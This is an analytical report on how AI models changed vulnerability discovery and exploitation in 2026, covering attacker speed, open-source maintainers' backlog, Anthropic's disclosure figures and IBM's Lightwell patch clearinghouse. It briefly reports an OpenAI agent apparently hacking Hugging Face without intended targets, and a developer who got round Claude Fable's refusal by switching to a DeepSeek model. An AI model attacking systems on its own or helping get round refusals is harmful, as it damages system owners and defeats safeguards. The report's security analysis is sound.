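Automation works less well against an unfamiliar network. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 40 human testers, half of them assisted by an AI model, with an AI agent working alone on the same test network. The people had eight hours each. The agent did not get a foothold on any machine inside the network. The study used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is much less capable than Mythos, so a stronger model might have got further. Mythos Preview did take over whole simulated networks in the UK government's tests, but nobody was defending them.

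Agents that run without restrictions leave a lot of evidence, which for now makes them easier to detect, according to Riley. This gives defenders a chance to catch them. A careful human attacker who wanted to stay hidden for a year would avoid leaving so much evidence, but being detectable may not matter to a criminal who wants to hit a thousand poorly monitored websites this week.

AI can also carry out attacks that nobody intended. Over the summer an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Otto notes that the agent didn't appear to be aiming at specific targets. Krishna's account, that more people are gaining the ability to attack, doesn't cover cases like this.

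### How long defenders have

The most widely quoted measure of attackers' speed is the mean time to exploit, which Mandiant, Google's incident response company, measures from the release of a patch. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant estimates that it fell to minus seven days in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The negative number means attackers were often using flaws before a patch existed.

A few long-running secret attacks can pull the average below zero, so an average of minus seven days doesn't mean that the typical flaw came under attack a week before its patch. For example, if attackers used one flaw 40 days before its patch, another 9 days after and a third 10 days after, the average would be minus seven days, even though two of the three victims could have protected themselves by installing the patch within a week.

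The figure is also from the year before Mythos, as are those from the security company Rapid7 (2026). Rapid7 counted the newly published flaws with a severity score of 7 or more out of 10 that it had confirmed were used in attacks, and found 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025. The median time between a flaw's publication and its entry on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack fell. Attackers were already speeding up when Krishna predicted that they would, so some of this year's acceleration would probably have happened without Mythos.

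Part of the earlier acceleration had little to do with flaws or AI. Many criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then pass the access to another group, such as one that demands a ransom. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Increasingly, the first group installs its partner's software during the break-in, so the partner doesn't have to wait for access.

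*M-Trends* is an annual report, so there is no comparable average for 2026 yet, but individual cases give some idea. A research agent called Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software without human help, and US government defenders issued an alert about it in February. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that one group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its becoming public, and five more were using it by the seventh day.

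In late August, attackers combined two zero-days in PaperCut's print management servers. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers using language models had produced working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations, and the security company GreyNoise believes the exploits used came from language models. Riley reports that in one case the attackers went from their first foothold to full administrative control of the network within minutes.

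Both waves of attacks came four days after disclosure, one before Mythos Preview and one after it. This suggests that a four-day delay had become dangerous, but it doesn't show that attackers had become faster. The researchers' one-day exploits better indicate how short the interval could get, because criminals can use similar models.

### Break-ins that need no new flaw

Many intrusions don't start with an exploit, so they would continue even if AI models made every exploit effortless. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, which took more than 500,000 hours, attackers got in with an exploit in 32% of intrusions, making it the most common method for the sixth year running. They talked somebody into giving access over the phone in 11%, used access left over from an earlier break-in in 10%, and used fraudulent emails in 6%.

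Kutscher traced the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to basic human and organisational failures, and did not consider that year's breaches to be the direct result of AI. But AI was already helping attackers in other ways. For instance, some malware queried a language model while it was running, to avoid detection.

AI can be central to an attack that didn't begin with a software flaw. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who got into a company's cloud account with an access token (a kind of password for software) left exposed on GitHub. The intruder switched on the company's AI services, set up machines and asked for more computing power to run AI work at the victim's expense. No patch would have kept the intruder out, so Lightwell, which supplies patches, could solve only part of Krishna's problem even if it worked perfectly.

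John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that we can now assume every attacker uses AI in some way. If he is right, reports of "AI attacks" are harder to interpret, because traces of AI in an intrusion are no longer good evidence that the attacker needed it.

### After Mythos-class models spread

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic extended access to more defenders, adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries to the programme's roughly 50 partners. The new organisations included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic wanted to offer similar abilities to everyone eventually, but wrote that this would require very robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It expected many other companies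 to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without such safeguards.

Within days, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to trusted partners and its safeguarded counterpart, Fable 5, to the public. The US government then ordered the company to suspend access to both. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the models' withdrawal to 12 June and their return to 1 July.

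Safeguards and vetting probably kept many would-be attackers away from the strongest models. For example, OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 completely when researchers used ordinary prompts in ExploitGym. But the people behind exploit_agent connected it to several leading commercial models and to models on their own machines, where no company can filter their requests. Neither Otto nor Riley names the models or connects any of the attacks to Mythos.

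Google's analysts counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025, a rise from about 11 a month to nearly 18. Rapid7's 2025 figure is higher than Google's even though it leaves out less severe flaws, so it is safer to compare each organisation's numbers only with its own. From January to August 2026, the number of new flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 to 10,740.

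Defenders searching with AI found a good share of the newly disclosed flaws, and attackers can try to exploit any flaw once it is published. Attackers with the same tools and skills as last year would probably have exploited more flaws this year because more were available. But attackers exploit only a tiny fraction of disclosed flaws, so the rise in disclosures alone can't explain the rise in attacks either. It matters much more whether the additional flaws are in software that attackers want to break into.

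Google's two autumn reports are also hard to reconcile. In September, its analysts attributed the increase mainly to the rapid use of flaws that were already public, and said there had been no flood of new zero-days. In November, they counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, up from 11 a month earlier in the year and a monthly average of eight in 2025. If the rate was 11 a month from January to July, about 99 of the 141 exploited flaws were zero-days by the end of August. The two reports may define their categories differently, or investigators may have discovered some of the August attacks later. August could also have been an unusual month.

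Krishna's prediction about speed has proved the most accurate. In September, Google had seen no attack that ran without human direction, but by November it had found one that automatically turned new patches into attacks. Exploits for newly public flaws can now appear within a day. His timing was good, though attackers were already getting faster and he could have made the same prediction in 2025.

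The evidence on skill is more mixed. Google's analysts see a "low barrier to entry" for systems like exploit_agent and expect attackers to keep using them. In September they also warned that AI was giving attackers with modest resources a reach that used to belong to governments (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). But wider reach doesn't necessarily mean that attacks need less skill, because it comes partly from automation, and one expert with an automated system can attack as many organisations as a large team of hackers. Nobody has measured how skilled the people behind this year's attacks were, but the failed zero-day campaign and the many broken PHP exploits suggest that average skill is often still not enough.

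There is no sign yet that a couple of dozen states have this ability. The government-linked groups in Google's November report include one with ties to China that was building an automated attack system, probably for spying, and a suspected North Korean group that used fake recruiter profiles. Both countries had experienced hackers long before Mythos. But a government that had just acquired the ability would have good reason to hide it, and investigators often take months to work out who was behind an intrusion. Six months is therefore too soon to say Krishna was wrong.

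## Why open-source flaws are found faster than they are fixed

Attackers can now build an exploit within a day of a flaw becoming public, so they benefit from every week a repair takes. In open-source software, a repair can take months. A model can search thousands of files without help, but a few people do most of the work after that.

### From suspected flaw to protected user

Suppose an AI model scans the photo library in the bank's app and flags the missing check on the length of titles. Several people still have work to do before the bank's customers benefit:

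1. Someone reproduces the flaw by uploading an overlong title and watching the library crash. This may be the finder or a security firm that the finder hires.
2. The same person rates the flaw's severity and checks that nobody has fixed it already.
3. The finder or the firm sends a private report to the maintainers, who repeat the checks and may disagree about the severity.
4. The maintainers write a patch, sometimes starting from the finder's suggestion, and test that it doesn't break anything for existing users.
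5. They release a new version, with an advisory explaining which older versions have the flaw.
6. The bank, like every other company with a copy of the library, tests the new version and installs it.

Triage, which means reproducing and rating a flaw, can take longer than the repair. Daniel Stenberg founded and leads curl, the data-transfer program that Mythos Preview scanned in May. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), he wrote that curl's seven-person security team usually answered a report within an hour, but needed anything from hours to several days to decide whether it described a real vulnerability. Most reports did not describe one. In the slides for his October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he added that a confirmed flaw is usually quick to fix.

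AI speeds up the search most because a company can run many copies of a model over many projects at once without asking anyone. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability discovery, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Triage still needs somebody who knows how people use the software. An overlong title might let an attacker into the server, or it might be harmless because every program that uses the library shortens titles first. Stenberg writes in his slides that AI is great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context".

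Models can also write patches, and repair goes much faster when the company that finds a flaw owns the code. Anthropic reported on 22 May that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By the same date, it knew of only 97 patches for the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026) copied that figure to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to the customers fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure. Open-source repair therefore seems to be limited more by who has the time and authority to accept a patch than by whether a model can write one.

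Installing patches is slow too. Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat, interviewed for RedMonk's *Securing Enterprise Open Source with Coalitions and Clearing Houses* (2026), cited an estimate that the average large company leaves half of its critical vulnerabilities unpatched for more than a year. Companies also now have more patches to test. At the 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracks, the number of severe flaws published in June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview was announced.

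### Where the figure of 3,900 came from

By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and had itself rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic's staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic then assumed that the unchecked flaws would turn out like the checked ones:

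1,094 ÷ 1,752 × 6,202 ≈ 3,873

This is the "nearly 3,900" in the Lightwell announcement. IBM wrote that Mythos Preview had "identified" that many severe flaws, whereas Anthropic wrote that the model was "on track to have surfaced" them. IBM's wording has some basis, because the model had already flagged all 6,202 findings and the projection estimates how many of those will prove to be severe flaws. But people had confirmed only 1,094. The other 2,779 or so were expected to come from the 4,450 findings that nobody had yet checked.

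The projection would be too high if the firms had started with the most alarming findings. It also depends on the firms' severity ratings, and maintainers seem to give lower ones. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines published findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings, whereas the firms agreed with 69% of them among the flaws they judged to be real (1,094 of 1,587). The samples contain different flaws, so the comparison is rough, but maintainers would probably have rated fewer than 3,900 flaws high or critical.

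Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers by 22 May. It had sent 175 of these without checking them, because some maintainers had asked for raw findings. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were recent, so the usual 90 days hadn't run out. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for those patches itself and was probably missing some. Maintainers also already had too much work, and even Anthropic's fairly slow stream of reports was adding to it.

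### The backlog since May

Anthropic (2026) last updated its public dashboard on 2 November. The new headline figures cover flaws of every severity, so they aren't comparable with the 75 patches for 530 severe flaws. The table therefore compares them with the May figures for all severities.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
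| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

(The November figures include findings from all of Anthropic's models, while the 23,019 suspected flaws in May came from Mythos Preview alone.)

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number without one tripled. The 90-day window no longer explains the low share, because Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, more than 160 days before 2 November. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, 967 would still have had no known patch.

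Some of the 967 may not need a fix, because Anthropic sent 1,129 of the May reports without checking them and has since found many duplicates among its reports. But it acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) that some severe flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without becoming public, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

Anthropic may still be undercounting patches, and its records don't always agree. In September, Garrity found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but only 202 in the detailed ledger behind it. Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of reviewed findings were real, partly because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That is weak evidence of false findings, because staff also withdraw an entry when they edit its details and create a new one, according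 to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). But Anthropic's rate counts as real both duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it overstates how many findings need a patch.

Most of the suspected flaws have not yet been reviewed. By early October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 and reviewed about 6,000 of them over six months. By 2 November, its models had found almost 9,000 more, but only a few hundred more had been reviewed. At the six-month average of 1,000 reviews a month, it would take more than two and a half years to review the remaining 31,590, even if the models stopped searching.

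Anthropic responded in October by offering maintainers findings that no human had reviewed. On its *OSS Scanner* page, Anthropic recommends this free service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws. Maintainers get the findings sooner but have to triage them themselves.

### Too few maintainers

In 2025, maintainers complained mainly about worthless AI-written reports. Stenberg's slides describe one that cited a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. The curl team stopped paying rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities on 1 February 2026 because the junk reports had become so bad.

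The reports improved in March. Stenberg wrote in April, in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), that about 15 to 16% of them now described a confirmed vulnerability, slightly more than before AI-written reports became common. Many of the others described ordinary bugs worth fixing. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend.

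Better reports make more work for maintainers, because a real flaw needs a patch, an advisory and a lot of correspondence, while a report about a function that doesn't exist can be closed quickly. Stenberg described the effect in *The pressure* (2026), published on 26 May, two days before IBM announced Lightwell. curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. He was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. Halfway through a release cycle, the team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project.

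The problem got worse in the autumn. In the 24 October issue of *Daniel's week* (2026), Stenberg reported about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the days that followed. If each takes three hours to assess, that is about 30 hours of work a day before anyone writes a patch.

To cope, the curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July, as it had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). *What the bliss taught us* (2026) sums up the result as "fine". Since 26 October, the team has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that anyone can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) presents this as a survival measure and estimates that more than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity.

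curl also joined Anthropic's scanning service. As Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, recounts, the first email arrived on 5 November and listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic's analysis had rated one of the 45 as medium severity and the other 44 as low.

Most of this work is therefore on flaws that are unlikely to cause a disaster. As of May, curl hadn't published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. Stenberg credits decades of careful engineering, so other projects may have worse undiscovered flaws and fewer people to deal with them. Anthropic reported in May that several maintainers were severely short of capacity, and that some had asked it to slow down to give them more time to design patches.

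Some widely used packages have no active maintainer. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a joint effort whose members include IBM, Red Hat and Anthropic. It will act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer. Its members also want to stop sending maintainers duplicate reports and conflicting patches for the same flaw.

Hellekson estimated that 60 to 70% of the software in a typical company's applications is "completely unsupported open source", though he said he was fudging the numbers. RedMonk's summary calls it open source "that nobody is paid to maintain", which is a stronger claim. For example, a company that uses curl without a support contract is running unsupported software, even though other companies' contracts pay for Stenberg to work on curl full-time. Red Hat sells support, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

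IBM's announcement claims that more than 90% of Fortune 500 companies rely on open-source software, citing Worldmetrics, a website that collects statistics. Even if accurate, the figure doesn't show how much each company relies on it. IBM gives more useful figures for its own software. It uses more than 62,000 open-source packages and has deep expertise in just over 10,000, or about one in six. A regional bank presumably uses fewer packages, but it also has far fewer engineers who could repair one.

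So far, AI companies have offered maintainers much more computing than money. Usage credits made up nearly all of Project Glasswing's launch commitment. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced another $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. Maintainers can use credits to have a model draft patches, but not to pay the people who review those patches. In May, Stenberg asked for more companies to fund curl so it could hire developers, but said he didn't expect much to change.

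One programme, described in Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), does supply people. The security firm uses OpenAI's models to search for flaws, while its own engineers check the findings and work on fixes with maintainers. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects. A maintainer still has to review each change, but that is much less work than starting from a suspected flaw.

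### Are users safer if nobody fixes the flaws?

If maintainers can't keep up, searching for more flaws could conceivably leave users worse off. A private report doesn't help attackers unless somebody leaks it or the finder publishes the details on a deadline before a patch exists. A patch can also reveal the flaw to attackers while most users are still running the old version. And reports of minor flaws take maintainers' time away from dangerous ones.

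The usual reply is that attackers would find the same flaws anyway. Anthropic says that different models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, and that it is seeing more rediscoveries as models improve. Garrity identified 18 flaws that already had patches by the time Anthropic reported them. Stenberg thought somebody else would probably have reported the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner if curl hadn't signed up. This evidence is about researchers and maintainers, though, and nobody knows how many of the flaws criminals have found.

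Both sides have a point, as an invented example shows. Suppose a library has 100 unknown flaws, attackers will find ten of them in the next year, and the maintainers have time to fix 20. If no defender looks for flaws, the attackers can use all ten. If a defender uses a model to find all 100 and the maintainers fix 20 at random, they will on average remove two of the attackers' ten. They will do better by starting with the flaws that are easiest to find. Users are safer even though 80 flaws remain. But if the defender publishes those 80, attackers will have 80 flaws to choose from instead of eight.

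So private discovery probably helps users even when most of the flaws go unfixed, as long as the extra reports don't crowd out more urgent work. Publishing flaws faster than maintainers can fix them could reverse that benefit, and disclosure deadlines are getting shorter. Anthropic will cut its 90-day limit to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, will move to a 60-day deadline in February 2027 and a 30-day deadline in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

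Anthropic argues that people can no longer expect a flaw to stay secret for 90 days. If attackers already know about it, a long wait leaves users exposed without warning. But Anthropic accepts that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. In May it said that severe flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, well within 30 days. That average presumably includes only flaws already patched, though, and 455 of the 530 Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

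Anthropic's new policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows 14 more days for maintainers who are making progress. It also commits Anthropic to seek agreement with a project on a manageable pace before sending it a large batch of findings. The deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as the 45 sent to curl.

The argument that attackers would find the flaws anyway is strongest for flaws that widely available models can detect. In April it was weaker for flaws that only Mythos Preview could find, because attackers might have needed many more months to discover them. But Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within a year, so leaving the code unsearched would not have kept those flaws hidden for long.

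Maintainers can't solve the problem by ignoring the reports either. Some opponents of AI have urged Stenberg to do that, but he replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it leaves users at risk.

Even if every flaw had a patch, companies would still have to install the patches. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, said at the launch of Akrites that the bank wanted to measure success in "patch deployment, not patch publication". According to RedMonk, many of Red Hat's customers can't use Lightwell yet because they have months of patches waiting to be installed, and joining would only add to the backlog.

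## What IBM committed to and how Lightwell works

When IBM announced Project Lightwell, it committed $5 billion but gave no timeline or breakdown for the spending. Axios reported that part of the money was going towards the project's 20,000 engineers. All of them already worked for IBM and were to work on Lightwell full-time.

Divided among 20,000 people, $5 billion is $250,000 each, a figure IBM has not given. Average spending per engineer can be no higher than this and is presumably lower, because the commitment also has to pay for AI models, computing and other expenses. Over one year, $250,000 would cover the salary and overheads of most software engineers. Over five years it comes to $50,000 a year, which would not pay for a typical engineer in the United States, though IBM describes the workforce as global.

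Since the engineers were already on the payroll, IBM might have spent much of the $5 billion on them anyway. It is safer to read the figure as the value of the resources IBM has assigned than as new spending, though engineers who are repairing other people's libraries aren't improving IBM's products. James Governor, who interviewed Red Hat's Gunnar Hellekson for RedMonk, recognised an old IBM habit of announcing that it would invest some number of billions in a field, such as Linux, to show the market what it considered important.

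The engineers are to help maintain upstream projects, triage large numbers of flaws with AI, and write and release patches. IBM has not said how many will do each job. Krishna told Axios that IBM had "probably 100 times more knowledge" of securing open source than anybody else. But IBM claims deep expertise in only about a sixth of the packages it uses, so its engineers will have to learn a lot of unfamiliar code.

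### Red Hat's old business, applied to more software

Customers have paid Red Hat for this kind of repair for decades. *IBM and Red Hat Bet $5B* (Ashley, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum, describes Lightwell as an extension of Red Hat's existing subscription model from the operating system to the libraries and frameworks that companies build into their applications.

The model relies on backporting, which means adapting a fix for a new version of some software so that it works in an older one. Suppose the bank's app uses version 2.4 of the photo library, while the two volunteers have moved on to version 3.2 and add the missing length check there. Since 2.4, they have renamed several functions and dropped an image format that the bank still accepts. The bank would have to rewrite part of its app and retest the whole app if it upgraded to get the one-line fix. A backport adds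 only the length check to 2.4.

Companies often "pin" a version of a software library, which means they set their systems to keep using that version until someone decides to change it. According to IBM's product page, *Lightwell* (2026), the service started with libraries for the programming language Java because regulated industries have the greatest need for fixes to pinned versions there.

Until now, IBM and Red Hat mostly backported fixes for components of their own platforms. Hellekson, who runs Lightwell, told RedMonk that they already knew how to staff that work. Lightwell covers independent libraries, programming tools, AI frameworks and data-streaming software that a customer may have downloaded directly from the internet.

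In an interview for the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Red Hat engineer Máirín Duffy said that people eager to make a name for themselves point their AI scanners at famous projects, such as curl and the Linux kernel. Duffy wants Lightwell to help with less exciting libraries that large companies rely on but few people examine.

FOSS Force's *Lightwell* (2026) compares part of Project Lightwell to a service from TuxCare, which for years has supplied security fixes for software that its developers no longer support. TuxCare covers products from many vendors, whereas FOSS Force considers Lightwell more closely tied to IBM and Red Hat. Lightwell's more distinctive feature is the clearinghouse, which lets a customer report a flaw that isn't public and ask for a fix.

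### How a flaw moves through the clearinghouse

Suppose the bank joins the clearinghouse. Members scan their own software and do the first round of triage, so the bank's engineers find the missing length check and confirm that an overlong title crashes version 2.4. The bank then submits the flaw anonymously. This presumably protects the bank, since anyone who obtained a report with its name on it would know which server to attack.

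According to the seven-step account in *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026), Red Hat next checks how severe the flaw is and whether it affects the version the bank runs. It then writes a patch for that exact version. Red Hat's *Patch delivery lifecycle*, which documents the wider Lightwell service, states that AI helps write patches and that every AI-generated patch goes through automated tests and human review before Red Hat distributes it.

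Red Hat builds the repaired library on its own machines and signs it digitally, so the bank's systems can confirm that the file came from Red Hat and that nobody has altered it since. The bank also gets the source code and a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside. The bank's build tools, the programs that assemble its app from hundreds of libraries, download the repaired version 2.4 from Red Hat's repository in place of the old copy. The bank still has to test its app and install the new version on its servers.

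All this happens under an embargo. Red Hat's general embargo policy requires staff to keep the fix, the details and usually the flaw's existence private until an agreed release date. Red Hat also promises not to tell a third party without permission from whoever reported the flaw. If that rule applies unchanged to Lightwell, the bank would have to agree before Red Hat told the two volunteers who maintain the library.

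Published accounts differ on when the volunteers hear about a flaw. In RedMonk's summary, the fix goes to clearinghouse members, then to a wider network of customers and, where a maintainer still exists, to the upstream project. In Red Hat's documentation for the wider network, the fix also goes upstream after customers have installed it, and public disclosure comes last. But in Poireault's account of the clearinghouse, Red Hat makes sure the fix is acceptable to the upstream project before it builds the package. These accounts are compatible if Red Hat consults maintainers privately early on and submits the code later. The order matters because volunteers who learn of a flaw only after paying customers have the fix can't warn or protect anyone else in the meantime.

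### What a subscription includes

IBM launched two commercial tiers on 8 July (IBM, 2026). Lightwell Network, the basic tier, gives any subscribing company access to the library of repaired packages. Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier adds the private channel for reporting flaws, fixes for the package versions a member runs, and help with disclosure.

Both are annual subscriptions, and IBM's product page lists no prices. On 1 December, IBM and Red Hat began selling Network on Amazon's online marketplace for business software through private offers, in which the seller quotes a price to each customer. So outsiders can't tell whether a regional bank could afford Lightwell, or what a member pays for each fix.

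In August, IBM (2026) offered Lightwell free to more than 185 research universities and 100 large non-profit organisations and think tanks, all in the United States.

The basic tier offers less help than Red Hat's customers may be used to. Under Red Hat's *Scope of Coverage*, Network customers don't get traditional technical support or help with applying patches. Red Hat decides which flaws to fix based on their severity, how easily attackers could exploit them and how much software they affect. It doesn't fix ordinary bugs or add features.

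Krishna told Axios in May that he expected Lightwell to expand beyond finance within days or weeks. Network opened to other industries about six weeks later, but the clearinghouse took more than four months. IBM and Red Hat first limited it to financial firms, citing the legal and disclosure arrangements each industry needs, and made it generally available on 6 October. *Red Hat's Lightwell Doesn't Wait for Upstream Maintainers to Act* (Rudra, 2026) says any company can now join, but IBM's product page still described Clearinghouse Premier as a service for preselected customers.

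### Results so far

IBM has published four counts of Lightwell's work, in two different units.

| Date | What IBM counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Repaired package versions | 6,500+ |
| 4 August | Repaired package versions | 8,000+ |
| 4 August | Previously undisclosed flaws fixed in those versions | 64 |
| 6 October | Previously unknown flaws fixed in Java libraries | 400+ |

In July, IBM called the 6,500 items "dependencies", meaning software that other programs rely on. Its August announcement shows they are package versions. If Red Hat adds the length check to versions 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6 of the photo library, that counts as three package versions, even though it fixes only one flaw. A single package version can also contain fixes for several flaws. With only 64 previously undisclosed flaws among 8,000 package versions, most of the early catalogue probably consisted of backported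 fixes for flaws already public.

Backports of that kind are useful to a company that can't upgrade, since attackers favour flaws that are already public. But these backports don't show that Lightwell can handle new flaws found by AI. Better evidence comes from October, when IBM (2026) reported that the two companies had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries and backported the patches. If the August and October announcements count new flaws in the same way, Lightwell fixed about 336 in the nine weeks between them, or about 37 a week.

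Hall (2026) recalls in *Lightwell Finds and Fixes 400+ Previously Unknown Java Vulnerabilities* that, as Red Hat prepared its announcement, the draft press release she received on a Friday put the number of flaws at 300, and the final version on Monday put it at 400. Hall takes the increase as proof of how quickly AI finds flaws. It may be, but a batch of older work could also have passed its last checks that weekend. IBM's October announcement gives neither severity ratings nor the number of the 400 flaws that came from customers' reports.

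The totals are small for a workforce of 20,000. By early August, ten weeks after the announcement, the catalogue held two repaired package versions for every five engineers. Perhaps most of the engineers had yet to move to the project, or were doing work not included in these counts, such as helping to maintain upstream code. IBM expects the catalogue to grow from thousands of packages to millions, which would require a much faster pace. The most recent announcement, on 1 December, has no new totals.

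Dividing either of these numbers by Anthropic's does not show how much of the problem Lightwell has solved. IBM cites Anthropic's figure of nearly 3,900 severe flaws from Mythos Preview on Lightwell's product page. The 400 fixed flaws would be about 10% of that figure, which at least compares flaws with flaws, while the 6,500 repaired packages would be 167% of it.

The 3,900 figure is a projection of severe flaws across a wide range of projects. Lightwell's 400 are flaws of unstated severity that IBM and Red Hat found in Java libraries in their own searches with several models. Some flaws may be in both groups, but there is no public list to check. Anthropic and IBM also count fixes differently. Anthropic counts flaws that upstream projects have patched, while IBM counts flaws that Red Hat has repaired for its customers. If Red Hat put the length check into the bank's copy while the volunteers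 were still considering it, IBM could count the flaw as fixed and Anthropic could still count it as open.

IBM's July, August and October announcements omit three figures that would help readers judge Lightwell: how long it takes to return a tested fix after a member reports a flaw, how many fixes upstream projects have accepted, and how many members have installed them.

### Paying members get fixes first

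Clearinghouse members can learn of flaws before they become public, as Rudra reports, and get fixes for the versions they run. Everyone else has to wait. Ashley warns that this could split open source into a trusted tier for subscribers and a raw one for everybody else, and that it concentrates a lot of trust in one company. If attackers broke into Red Hat's repository, or Red Hat shipped a bad patch, many banks could install the same faulty library at once.

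IBM and Red Hat reply that they share fixes upstream, so subscribers pay for repairs that others eventually get for free. Hellekson told RedMonk that this is a win in every direction. He has a point, because a bank that wrote its own patch might never share it. People who use the photo library without paying would then stay exposed until somebody else found the flaw.

But they benefit only once the fix reaches them. An upstream patch to version 3.2 also doesn't repair 2.4, so a small company that has pinned 2.4 and can't afford Lightwell would still have to upgrade or backport the fix itself. IBM's free programme helps some organisations in this position, but it excludes small businesses and everyone outside the United States.

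Ashley also questions the economics. Thousands of companies now check and fix the same flaws independently. In an invented example, if a hundred banks each spend $20,000 repairing the photo library, they spend $2 million on one missing check. A clearinghouse can do the job once and spread the cost, but only if enough companies join. Better AI could also weaken the case for an intermediary, because each bank might soon be able to generate its own patch cheaply. Hellekson and Governor respond, in RedMonk's summary, that nobody needs to scan OpenSSL separately, and that a fix should end up as ordinary, fixed code instead of something an AI has to keep rediscovering. Even with cheap patches, banks would still have to pay to check them and to maintain a hundred slightly different versions of the library.

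### Keeping the fix secret

An embargo protects members only while the flaw stays secret, but Lightwell has to give members information that reveals it. They receive source code along with the finished package, so an attacker who obtained the code could work back from the fix to the flaw, as exploit_agent does with public patches.

Every company that gets the fix early is another place it could leak from. The risk is modest with eleven banks, but much greater if Red Hat sends an embargoed fix to every Network subscriber before public disclosure, which is the order its documentation describes. An attacker could buy a subscription under a false name or break into a company that has one.

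Engineers outside IBM and Red Hat doubt that long embargoes can still work. The programmer Simon Willison describes a developer who showed that AI agents can often find a new flaw from the slightest hint that it exists. The developer, who switched to a DeepSeek model when Claude Fable refused to help, concluded that open-source embargo practices seem incompatible with such rapid discovery. Willison also quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, whose project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one recent month.

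When more people search the same code, more people also have to keep its flaws secret. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026), who runs a company that advises on disclosure, expects AI-assisted searches of widely used code to produce many more cases in which several organisations must coordinate one release. For example, Red Hat might learn of the bank's flaw through the clearinghouse in the same week that an unrelated researcher reports it to the volunteers. The volunteers, who don't know about Red Hat's embargo, could publish a patch the next day.

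Some maintainers won't keep such secrets. Brockmeier (2025) reported for the news site LWN that the maintainer of libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML, had rejected security embargoes. The curl team now handles its less serious reports in public. With projects like these, Red Hat may have to either tell the maintainers, which ends the secret, or leave them uninformed while its customers install the fix.

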